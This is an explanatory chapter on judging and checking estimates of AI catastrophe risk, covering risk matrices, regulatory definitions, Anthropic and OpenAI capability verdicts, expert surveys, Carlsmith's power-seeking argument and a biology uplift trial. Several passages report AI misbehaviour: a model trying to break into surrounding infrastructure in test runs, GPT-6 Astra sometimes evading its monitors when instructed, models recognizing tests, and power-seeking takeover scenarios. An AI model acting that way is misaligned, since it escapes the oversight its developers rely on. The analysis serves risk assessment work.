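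A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood bands against severity bands, with a rating or color in each cell. It fits on one page and lets managers compare very different hazards, but it can rank them wrongly. Suppose the experts settle on 0.9 percent for the attack. The expected loss is $450,000, but the likelihood falls into the band below 1 percent. A billing failure with a 1.1 percent chance of costing $12 million has an expected loss of only $132,000. Both are in the same severity band, so if each higher likelihood band gets a higher rating, the matrix ranks the billing failure above the attack.

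The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such errors can be systematic. Take a grid with two bands on each side, where likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1 and the bands meet at 0.5. A hazard is "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if one is above. Now suppose that the more severe hazards are rarer, so that the two values always add up to 0.75:

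| Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

Every "low" hazard on this line is a larger risk than every "medium" one, so managers who followed the matrix would do worse than if they chose at random. Catastrophes tend to follow this pattern, since the worst ones are usually the rarest. Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

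The IPCC reports likelihood and confidence on separate scales. It rates confidence from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees, and normally states a likelihood only when confidence is high. An analyst who relaxed that rule might rate the hospital attack "very unlikely (low confidence)", where "very unlikely" means a probability of 0 to 10 percent. From "low confidence", the managers would learn that more research could change the estimate. But "very unlikely" is too coarse for rare disasters, because it covers both a one in ten chance and a one in a million chance. For the hospital, reporting the interval with a confidence level and the 2 percent threshold would be more useful than any of these forms alone.

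### What the rules accept

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it must build risk models from their scenarios, using state-of-the-art methods, and then "estimate the probability and severity of harm". The estimates may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The Code accepts a risk score such as "moderate", a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. Developers therefore have to judge how likely the harm is, but they don't have to give a number and can use a matrix despite Cox's objections.

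The Code separately asks developers to define measurable risk tiers by what an AI system can do. These tiers resemble the capability thresholds developers already used and are easier to check than a probability. But like a benchmark score, a tier describes only the AI system, so it doesn't replace an estimate of the harm.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by the size and cause of the harm. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced AI system will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The system must also have done one of three things:

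- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The hospital attack would probably not qualify, because it costs $50 million and criminals direct the AI system. The law sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material", so two developers could agree on a 1 percent estimate and still disagree about whether the definition applies. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess their own capability thresholds.

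### Anthropic's verdict on weapons

Anthropic has one threshold for help with making known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with making new ones (CB-2). Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

This verdict combines a measured comparison with judgment. Across Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released three weeks earlier. Anthropic had judged that certain weaknesses disqualified Mythos 5.1 from CB-2, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of them. The company concluded that these failures limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts.

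The assessment therefore depends heavily on the earlier verdict, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 presents with some uncertainty. That verdict was based mostly on the views of people who had worked with the model and found its strategic judgment, new ideas and technical advice below expert level. Anthropic had called the CB-2 verdict for Mythos 5, the previous model in the series, "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Because modest improvements add up, comparing each model with the last is safe only if developers occasionally run a fresh test against the threshold itself.

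The threshold's wording has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of such changes, CB-2 used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The threshold now depends on whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but read literally, the new wording means a model could substantially help an expert-backed team and still be judged "not CB-2".

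Anthropic did not let its safeguards depend entirely on the verdict. It released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. But safeguards reduce risk only while running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons were missing from contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Their absence increased the risk but would not have changed a capability verdict. Anthropic again assumed CB-1 capabilities for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which came out after Opus 5.5.

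### Ratings in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which come closer to estimating harm. The August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument about misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend, into claims with verbal ratings. One claim is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence, rating such misalignment "unlikely" on two of them and only "somewhat unlikely" on the other two.

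The stronger conclusion can be sound if the four lines are independent. Suppose each line alone would reduce an even chance to 25 percent. If they are independent, all four together would reduce it to about 1 percent. If all four would miss the same problem, such as a model that recognizes when people are testing it, the probability could stay close to 25 percent. Written claims let an outsider see which of these assumptions matters, but the words alone don't show how much weight each line carries.

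In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Three weeks earlier, it had rated the alignment risk from another model, Claude Opus 5, as very low. Readers can tell from the new rating that the estimate rose, but not whether it doubled or increased tenfold.

Anthropic's August report rates the risk from automated AI research as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by a security writer, finds noticeably less conviction behind this rating because the best task-based tests could no longer measure further gains. Anthropic's February report had rated the risk "very low". METR (2026), which reviewed that section with access to some non-public material, did not think the report adequately supported the conclusion. METR could make this criticism without offering its own probability because Anthropic had published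 its reasons along with the rating.

### OpenAI's verdict on cyber attacks

An AI system reaches Critical, OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, had reached this level. It based this on a few days of preliminary tests and on expert assessments.

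"Cannot rule out" is close to what Lohn means by high Plausibility. OpenAI didn't have enough evidence against Critical capability, but we can't tell from the phrase how much evidence it had in favor. Being unable to rule out the capability was enough for OpenAI to tighten security and pause internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Anthropic reasoned the same way in May 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections before determining whether the model needed them. Acting at this point makes sense if waiting could cause serious harm and the precautions are easy to reverse.

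By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three main pieces of evidence:

- Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether an AI system can write attacks for known flaws.
- OpenAI worried that Astra had seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws along the way.
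- In assessments led by experts, Astra found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

The benchmarks alone could not have justified this verdict, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws and ExploitBench uses known ones. The expert-led work is much closer to the definition, but OpenAI's examples cover one browser and one operating system, while the definition requires "many" systems. The company therefore had to judge that the ability would extend to others. This judgment was cautious, since the verdict required OpenAI to use stronger safeguards.

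OpenAI's second judgment was that those safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests where people try to trick a model into helping with cyber attacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also face filters and account checks that this test left out, so the true figure should be lower, but we can't tell how much lower from the refusal rate alone.

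In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI had also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers instructed it to.

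## Comparing estimates that should agree

In July 2026, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported that experts saw a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that "could kill millions" within five years. In September, the Forecasting Research Institute put experts' estimate of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. Both figures come from large panels of people who work on AI. An analyst can test whether the gap means one panel is badly wrong without collecting new data. The first step is to compare definitions, because the other checks mean little if the panels answered different questions.

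### Two panels and two kinds of catastrophe

The one-in-five figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, from loss of privacy to weapons, over the five years to September 2030. For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, and the points on the highest level gave the probability of catastrophe. Assuming no additional safeguards, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

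The lower figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as coming from industry, academia and policy. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the survey wave that asked about catastrophes.

| | MIT Delphi study | LEAP |
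|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Over 1 million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a civilizational scale | Over 10 percent of the people alive die within five years |
| Cause | One of 24 listed risks | AI, directly |
| Safeguards | None beyond existing ones | No assumption in the overall figure |
| Answer | 100 points over five levels | A probability for the outcome |
| Panel's figure | Mean | Median |
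| Date | September to November 2025 | May and June 2026 |

The estimates concern very different outcomes. Ten percent of the world's population is about 800 million people, so LEAP's threshold for deaths is 800 times the MIT study's, and no financial loss can meet it. Deaths, financial losses, or an intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy can each meet the MIT study's threshold, though Axios reported only the deaths criterion.

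A loss of $100 billion is less than a tenth of one percent of the world's yearly economic output. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. The paper's description can also be read as allowing experts to add up smaller losses over five years. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Even if AI progresses slowly, the median LEAP expert expects $25 billion for 2026 and $35 billion for 2028, so the total from 2026 on would pass $100 billion during 2029. AI would cause only part of these losses, but an expert who added up AI-assisted fraud worldwide could reasonably give a high probability, while another who pictured a single disaster gave a low one.

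LEAP also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050 and a 25 percent chance by 2031. The Forecasting Research Institute's wording leaves it unclear whether the 25 percent figure assumes that such an event happens at some point. If the figure does assume this, the chance by 2031 is about 0.62 × 0.25, or 15.5 percent. Members of the same panel therefore gave 0.3 percent for one kind of AI disaster and 15 to 25 percent for another, over almost the same period. The second estimate is 50 to 80 times the first, which is about as large as the 70-fold gap between the two headline figures.

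So the choice of outcome could explain the whole gap, but we don't know that it does. Fifty deaths is a far lower threshold than a million, and some LEAP experts may have been thinking of events like a train crash. The 21.5 percent also covers only one of the 24 risks, so the same panel's estimate for a catastrophe from any of them would have to be at least that high.

Several other differences push the MIT figures up, including the assumption about safeguards. When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to assume pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 percent. LEAP's experts could take into account whatever safeguards they expected.

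Using means can also make estimates differ. If seven of ten experts say 1 percent and three say 50, the mean is 15.7 percent and the median is 1. The two differ most when experts disagree sharply, as Saeri and colleagues report theirs did about how many points to put on catastrophe.

The answer form may also affect the estimates. People tend to spread points across the boxes a form offers, and an even spread over five boxes puts 20 percent on catastrophe. Even with pragmatic safeguards, the estimated probability of catastrophe was at least 5 percent for all 24 risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy. Such different risks probably share this floor partly because of the form.

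The panels' members also differ, though it's less clear how much this matters. Some of the MIT experts nominated themselves, and all of them rated only risks in their own fields, which Saeri and colleagues think may have made the panel more worried than experts in general. They also warn that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. But LEAP's superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70 percent chance by 2050, more than the experts did. The dates can't easily explain the gap, because the panel with the lower figures answered later, after AI had advanced further.

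Given these differences, the two panels may really disagree, but probably by a factor of a few rather than 70. Asking both panels one identically worded question would settle by how much.

Estimates that seem to agree need the same check. The hospital's fault tree gave 2.9 percent and the mean of its three experts' estimates was 3.7 percent, but the figures are close by coincidence, because they measure different things. The first is the chance of losing the records permanently in a given year, whoever the intruder is. The second is the chance that, before the end of 2027, criminals using AI will make the records unavailable for 72 hours.

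### Testing parts against the whole

Once the definitions match, an analyst can check whether the probabilities are coherent, meaning that they could all be true together. A scenario can't be more likely than an outcome that includes it. If no two of several scenarios can happen together, their probabilities can't add up to more than the probability of an outcome that includes them all.

Published forecasts usually pass the simplest version of this test, which is that an AI catastrophe can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that the AI models behind the Automated AI Risk Outlook estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at under 5 percent, and of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5 percent. In LEAP, the median expert gave 10 percent for AI and 15 percent for any cause by 2100, assuming rapid AI progress. Passing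 doesn't make a forecast accurate, since both figures could be halved and still pass.

The MIT figures can be consistent even though eighteen risks at 10 percent or more add up to at least 180 percent, because the risks overlap. A terrorist who makes a bioweapon with an AI system's help, for example, could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Treating the risks as independent would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 1 − 0.9¹⁸ or more, which is at least about 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against such a conclusion because they never asked for the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. The published figures show only that the chance of at least one catastrophe is between 21.5 and 100 percent.

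Conditional forecasts allow a stricter test, because the overall probability must equal the average of the conditional ones, weighted by how likely each condition is. The median LEAP expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 percent if AI progress is slow, 1 percent if it is rapid, and 0.3 percent overall. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, these figures would imply a 24 percent chance of rapid progress. The corresponding figures for 2050 are 1, 5 and 2 percent, which would imply a 25 percent chance, close to the 2030 result. This is only a rough test, because LEAP also has a moderate scenario, which would lower the implied chance of rapid progress, and because medians don't have to average out exactly.

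Whether estimates agree also depends on how they are defined. The survey behind Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* asked experts what percentage of panelists would eventually choose "rapid" as the best description of progress by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported the average answer, 23 percent, as the average expert's chance of rapid progress, which makes it look like an excellent match. But an expert who thought rapid progress impossible would still answer 23 if she was sure that 23 percent of panelists would choose "rapid" and most of the others "moderate." The institute corrected its wording after readers pointed this out.

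Medians cause another problem when an analyst adds scenarios up. Suppose three experts each worry about a different scenario, giving it 9 percent and the other two zero. The median for each scenario is zero, so the medians add up to zero, even though all three experts put the total at 9 percent. Means add up correctly, but it is best to check whether each expert's own answers add up, because an average can hide one person's contradiction.

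Analysts can't tell from an inconsistency alone which estimate is wrong. Suppose the hospital's experts put the total risk of an attack at 3.7 percent, then give 2 percent for entry through a deceived employee, 1.5 percent through a software flaw and 1 percent through a supplier. If no attack can count under two of these routes, the total should be at least 4.5 percent. The experts may have overestimated the individual routes because each one sounded plausible once described. Or they may have set the total too low because they didn't think of suppliers until they saw the list.

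The list should also include a line for everything else. If the estimates for an outcome's named scenarios add up exactly to the total, the experts have in effect given anything else a probability of zero. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people fault trees for a car that won't start. When the psychologists left out major branches, people raised their estimate for "all other problems" much less than they should have. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) took care to avoid this mistake when estimating the probabilities of possible global catastrophes. One forecaster remarked that the leftover category came out among the most probable, although the group had tried to list everything that could plausibly go wrong.

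### Carlsmith's six premises

The next check compares a decomposed estimate, which an analyst computes from separate estimates of the steps, with a direct estimate of the whole outcome. The best-known decomposed estimate for loss of control comes from Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

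| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
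| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, with effects such as over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent and called it "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. Modest increases in the probabilities of several premises can produce a change of that size. Raising each of the first five by about 15 percent of its value, for example from 65 to 75 percent and from 40 to 46 percent, would double the product.

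The figure also covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true. Carlsmith points out that there are other reasons to worry about AI, so the figure shouldn't be used as an estimate of total risk. Analysts can't test it directly against LEAP's figures either, because people could permanently lose power without a tenth of them dying, and an AI-assisted epidemic that no AI system intended could kill a tenth of them.

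### Does multiplying many steps make the answer too low?

Critics say this method makes almost any outcome look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. A 50 percent chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2 percent chance overall, but he won the nomination.

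According to Yudkowsky, people make several errors that all lower the product. They estimate later steps without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be higher. People also avoid probabilities close to 100 percent. If six steps each have a true probability of 90 percent, the outcome has a 53 percent chance, but an analyst who never gives a step more than 80 percent will get at most 26 percent. Finally, people leave out other routes to the same outcome.

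These errors come from choosing the probabilities rather than from multiplying them, so the remedy is to choose them more carefully. Carlsmith stated each premise as conditional on the earlier ones, cautioned readers about the multi-step form, and added an appendix meant to guard against its problems.

It's also not obvious that imagining the earlier steps more fully would raise his figures. By the fifth premise, AI systems have already caused over a trillion dollars in damage. This suggests that they are powerful and hard to control, which should raise the probability that they take over. But the damage is also an enormous warning, and people would probably respond to it, which should lower the probability.

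Direct estimates have biases too. In 1982, forecasters questioned by Tversky and Kahneman thought a break in diplomatic relations was more likely when they also read about an invasion that might cause it. A vivid story can raise a direct estimate in the same way, while a list of steps can lower a decomposed one. We can't tell from these biases which estimate is closer to the truth in a particular case, or conclude from one failed forecast about Trump that multiplying the probabilities of the steps usually gives too low an estimate.

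The comparison is still useful because it can help find the source of a disagreement. Suppose a reader accepts all six premises as the right steps but puts the whole outcome at 10 percent when asked directly. Carlsmith's product is 5 percent, and raising the probability of each premise by an average of about 12 percent of its value would close the gap. She could find where they differ by also estimating the chance that all the premises up to a given step are true. If she gives 14 percent for the first four, she agrees with Carlsmith up to that point and must think it less likely than he does that people could recover afterwards. If she gives 26 percent, she agrees with him about recovery but disagrees about the earlier premises, such as how AI systems will behave.

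### The same question about SaferAI's cyber models

One reader raised a similar challenge with SaferAI's researchers in an online discussion of their cyber models. He suspected that security experts would give better estimates if SaferAI described an AI system's abilities in detail and asked directly for the yearly damage. The experts could then account for effects the models leave out, such as profitable attacks attracting more criminals and defenders responding. He still wanted the experts to explain their reasoning, because that makes an estimate easier to audit.

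The researchers replied that experts had told them narrower questions were easier to think about. They also cited a textbook on elicitation that refers to three studies, from 1988 to 1996, where questions about parts produced better estimates. But they acknowledged that these studies might not apply to their models, and that errors in combining the parts could cancel the gain. Their main reason for dividing up an attack is that a single figure for damage doesn't show which step or safeguard matters most.

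They also said that experts agreed more easily on the narrow questions, which the reader thought was a poor reason to prefer them. If experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine. The modelers then settle that disagreement when they choose a formula, and the result leaves out the uncertainty. One researcher answered that experts who estimate a total may just be imagining different attacks. But he allowed that averaging over different attacks might be good, and said SaferAI had not tested this.

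The reader is probably right about the total, at least where experts know much more about an AI system than its two benchmark scores. SaferAI is right that a hospital needs to know which step to defend. The two methods therefore serve different purposes, and comparing their results would also provide a check. SaferAI wants to do this but hasn't had the time or money, since human estimates for a single scenario cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks. Asking experts who have already been briefed one more question, about the total, would cost much less.

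### Agreement in ranking and agreement in size

Analysts can also compare two risk models with different structures. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues largely agreed that the field will need several models, partly because the best model for judging a threshold may not be the best for choosing a safeguard. An analyst can be more confident in results that are similar across models built on different assumptions, and can use differences in the results to see which assumptions matter most.

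Models can also agree on the order of the options while disagreeing about the amounts. Suppose two models estimate a hospital group's yearly losses and how much three safeguards would save:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss without new safeguards | $30 million | $120 million |
| Saved by separate backups | $12 million | $60 million |
| Saved by better mail filters | $6 million | $20 million |
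| Saved by staff training | $3 million | $10 million |

The estimated losses differ fourfold, but both models rank the safeguards in the same order. Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than the accuracy of the amounts. That is true if the group has already decided to spend a fixed sum and the safeguards cost about the same. But if the backups cost $15 million a year, they are worth buying according to model B but not model A, so agreement on the ranking doesn't help. It also doesn't help a regulator who wants to know whether losses exceed $50 million.

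One way to get a single figure is to average the models. Weather forecasters and epidemiologists use Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted well. With equal weights, the two estimates average $75 million, but if model A gets 80 percent of the weight, the average is $48 million. Weather forecasters can check their models against the next day's weather, but no AI risk model has a comparable record. Whoever sets the weights therefore largely decides the answer, so it is more honest to show both figures.

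### Sensitivity and Shapley stability

An analyst can also do a sensitivity analysis within a single model, changing one input at a time across its plausible range and recomputing the result. In the example of ransomware gangs using AI, 120 gangs each made three attempts a year, 8 percent of attempts succeeded, and each success cost $1.1 million, for a yearly loss of $31.7 million. The ranges below are invented.

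| Input | Plausible range | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 100 to 150 | $26 million to $40 million |
| Attempts per gang | 2 to 4 | $21 million to $42 million |
| Success rate | 4 to 12 percent | $16 million to $48 million |
| Damage per success | $0.5 million to $3 million | $14 million to $86 million |

If a regulator's limit is $45 million, only the success rate or the damage could push the loss above it on its own. Better data on those two would be worth paying for, while an exact count of the gangs probably wouldn't change the decision. But changing one input at a time can understate how much the loss could vary. The loss ranges from $4 million with all four inputs at the bottom of their ranges to $216 million with all four at the top.

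Sensitivity analysis also can't detect something missing from the model. If a model has no input for defenders' responses, the analysis can't show whether they matter.

SaferAI found that its human-estimated ransomware model was much more sensitive to BountyBench scores than to Cybench scores. This may be because the BountyBench tasks are harder and more realistic, so the experts inferred more about real attacks from success on them. This sensitivity also makes the model's results depend heavily on how well one small benchmark represents real attacks.

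Shapley values, which divide the increase in risk among the factors that caused it, allow a related test. The analyst calculates them from different experts' estimates and checks whether the factors stay in the same order. Suppose three panels estimate how much AI multiplies each factor in the gangs' attacks:

| Share of the increase | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 16% | 20% | 16% |
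| Attempts per gang | 35% | 25% | 41% |
| Success rate | 41% | 52% | 8% |
| Damage per success | 8% | 4% | 35% |
| Total increase in loss | 3.2 times | 3.8 times | 3.2 times |

Panels 1 and 3 give the same total, but panel 1 thinks AI mainly helps gangs succeed more often, and panel 3 thinks that is the least important effect. Panel 2 gives a higher total but ranks the causes in the same order as panel 1. Panels 1 and 2 therefore agree more closely on what matters for choosing a defense, although the totals alone would suggest that panels 1 and 3 do.

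Jackson and colleagues recommend both tests as partial checks on a model's quality, while stressing that a stable model can still misrepresent the world.

### How many independent opinions are there?

When estimates agree, the analyst still has to ask whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Ten thermometers from a batch that reads two degrees too high will agree with each other, and adding ten more from that batch won't correct the error. Averaging reduces errors that vary between estimates, but not an error they all share.

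The standard formula for the effective number of independent estimates is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ), where *n* is the number of equally noisy estimates and ρ (rho) is the correlation of their errors with each other. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical.

| Estimates | Correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
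| 100 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 272 | 0.1 | 9.7 |

If the correlation ρ between experts' errors is 0.5, ten experts provide less information than two independent ones, and adding more experts can never raise the total above two. In general, the limit is 1/ρ independent experts. Adding one person who reasons from different evidence is therefore often more useful than doubling the panel.

Nobody knows how correlated experts' errors are in forecasts of AI catastrophe, because measuring this requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known. Disagreement within a panel doesn't reveal it, since experts can differ widely and still be too high or too low on average.

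But even a small correlation between experts' errors makes published ranges too narrow. Saeri and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent for catastrophe from dangerous capabilities. They calculated it by repeatedly resampling the experts' answers. This measures how much the average depends on who took part, but not any error the experts all share. If the errors of 100 experts had a correlation of 0.1, the interval would have to be about 3.3 times wider. The Delphi method may increase this correlation, since experts see each other's answers between rounds.

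Studies can share people as well. Krystal Jackson, Deepika Raman and Malcolm Murray co-wrote both the workshop paper on risk modeling and the MIT study. Marta Ziosi, lead author of the paper on open problems in risk management, also co-wrote the MIT study. Many of the MIT study's authors served on its panel. If these publications agree that AI risks are large and poorly managed, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

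According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each AI model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits its own probabilities. This prevents the models from copying each other directly, but they share training text and may also find the same pages, possibly including the institute's own surveys of experts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, four models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent models.

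A scenario and an estimate can depend on each other in the same way. SaferAI's experts estimate the steps of attacks its analysts have already described to them. Their figures help show how likely the described attack is, but not whether the analysts chose the right attack. To test that, an analyst could ask another group to estimate the total before showing them the scenario, and then ask which attacks they had in mind.

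### What to do when estimates still disagree

Suppose the hospital's analysts redraw the fault tree to match the experts' question and get 1.5 percent. The experts' direct estimate is still 3.7 percent, and the managers should buy the $1 million backup network if the chance is above 2 percent. The analysts could proceed as follows:

1. Save both original figures, with the reasons for them, before anyone makes changes.
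2. Check again that both figures cover the same event and period and assume the same safeguards, and that each set of estimates is coherent.
3. Ask the experts who gave the direct estimate to go through the tree and mark each step they dispute and each route they think is missing.
4. Change the story or the model, depending on what they mark, and recompute the result.
5. Compare the new figures with the decision threshold. If they are on opposite sides of it, report both.

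The story needs revising if someone shows that a step can't happen as written or that a route is missing. An expert might point out that a software supplier can log in to the hospital's network remotely, a route nobody had included. If attacks through the supplier add 0.8 percentage points and don't overlap with the other routes, the tree's total rises to 2.3 percent. Both estimates are now above 2 percent, so the managers can buy the network even though the estimates still differ.

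If everyone accepts the scenario but not how the model combines the figures, the model needs revising. In the case of the intruder who wipes the backups first, for example, the analysts should replace the general backup failure rate with the rate during an attack. Adding detail to the scenario wouldn't fix this if the formula still treated the attack and the backup failure as independent.

Sometimes the direct estimate is the one that should change. If the experts can't name a missing route or a step they dispute, they may have been reacting to a recent attack in the news. The analysts can ask them to estimate again, privately, after going through the tree. But an expert may have a good reason to stay above the tree's figure, such as knowing that attackers often find routes nobody listed.

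In that case, the analysts should report both figures and explain that the listed routes carry a 1.5 percent risk, while the experts put the total at 3.7 percent because they allow for unlisted routes. The choice depends on whether the managers want to pay for protection against attacks nobody can yet describe, and on whether separate backups would help against them. Reporting only the average, 2.6 percent, would favor buying the network without showing the managers that the choice depends on these questions.

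The analysts should also avoid adjusting the tree's inputs until it produces 3.7 percent. Several of the probabilities are uncertain, so they could easily find plausible-looking values that give that result. SaferAI hopes to use direct estimates to calibrate its detailed models, which could help it find unrealistic steps. But after a model has been tuned to match a direct estimate, the match is no longer evidence that either is right.

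## Testing scenarios and estimates against trials and events

Two estimates can agree and both be wrong, so analysts eventually have to compare them with what happens. An insurer can check a flood model against decades of flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, because none has happened and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the models.

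Years without an event also do little to show which estimate is right. Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic is 1 percent a year under one model and 0.1 percent under another. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is then 90 percent under the first model and 99 percent under the second. Someone who initially thought the two models equally likely to be right would, after those ten years, give the second a 52 percent chance.

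Partial validation means testing one part of a risk model against data when nobody can test the whole. The analyst takes one link of a scenario, writes down what the model predicts for it, measures it, and revises the model. The AI Futures Project did something similar when it graded the dated predictions in *AI 2027*. Jackson and colleagues suggest using randomized trials, in which a random subset of participants gets an AI system. Trials are expensive, so analysts can use a sensitivity analysis to find the best link to test, which is one that is very uncertain and has a large effect on the overall estimate.

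### The biology trial

In many scenarios of biological misuse, a language model helps someone without laboratory experience do work that used to require training. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models give this help in a trial in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people to two groups. Both groups could use the Internet, and one could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

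Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was the share who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a type not known to cause disease. Together these tasks model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors didn't know which group had produced the samples.

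Four of the 77 participants with language models completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Before anyone knew this, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians:

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
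| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists know the work best, but their forecasts were the least accurate. The trial is strong evidence against the 27 percent forecast. If each participant with a language model had a 27 percent chance of succeeding, the probability of four or fewer successes would be about one in a million. The trial is much weaker evidence about uplift, because the comparison between the groups depends on only nine successes.

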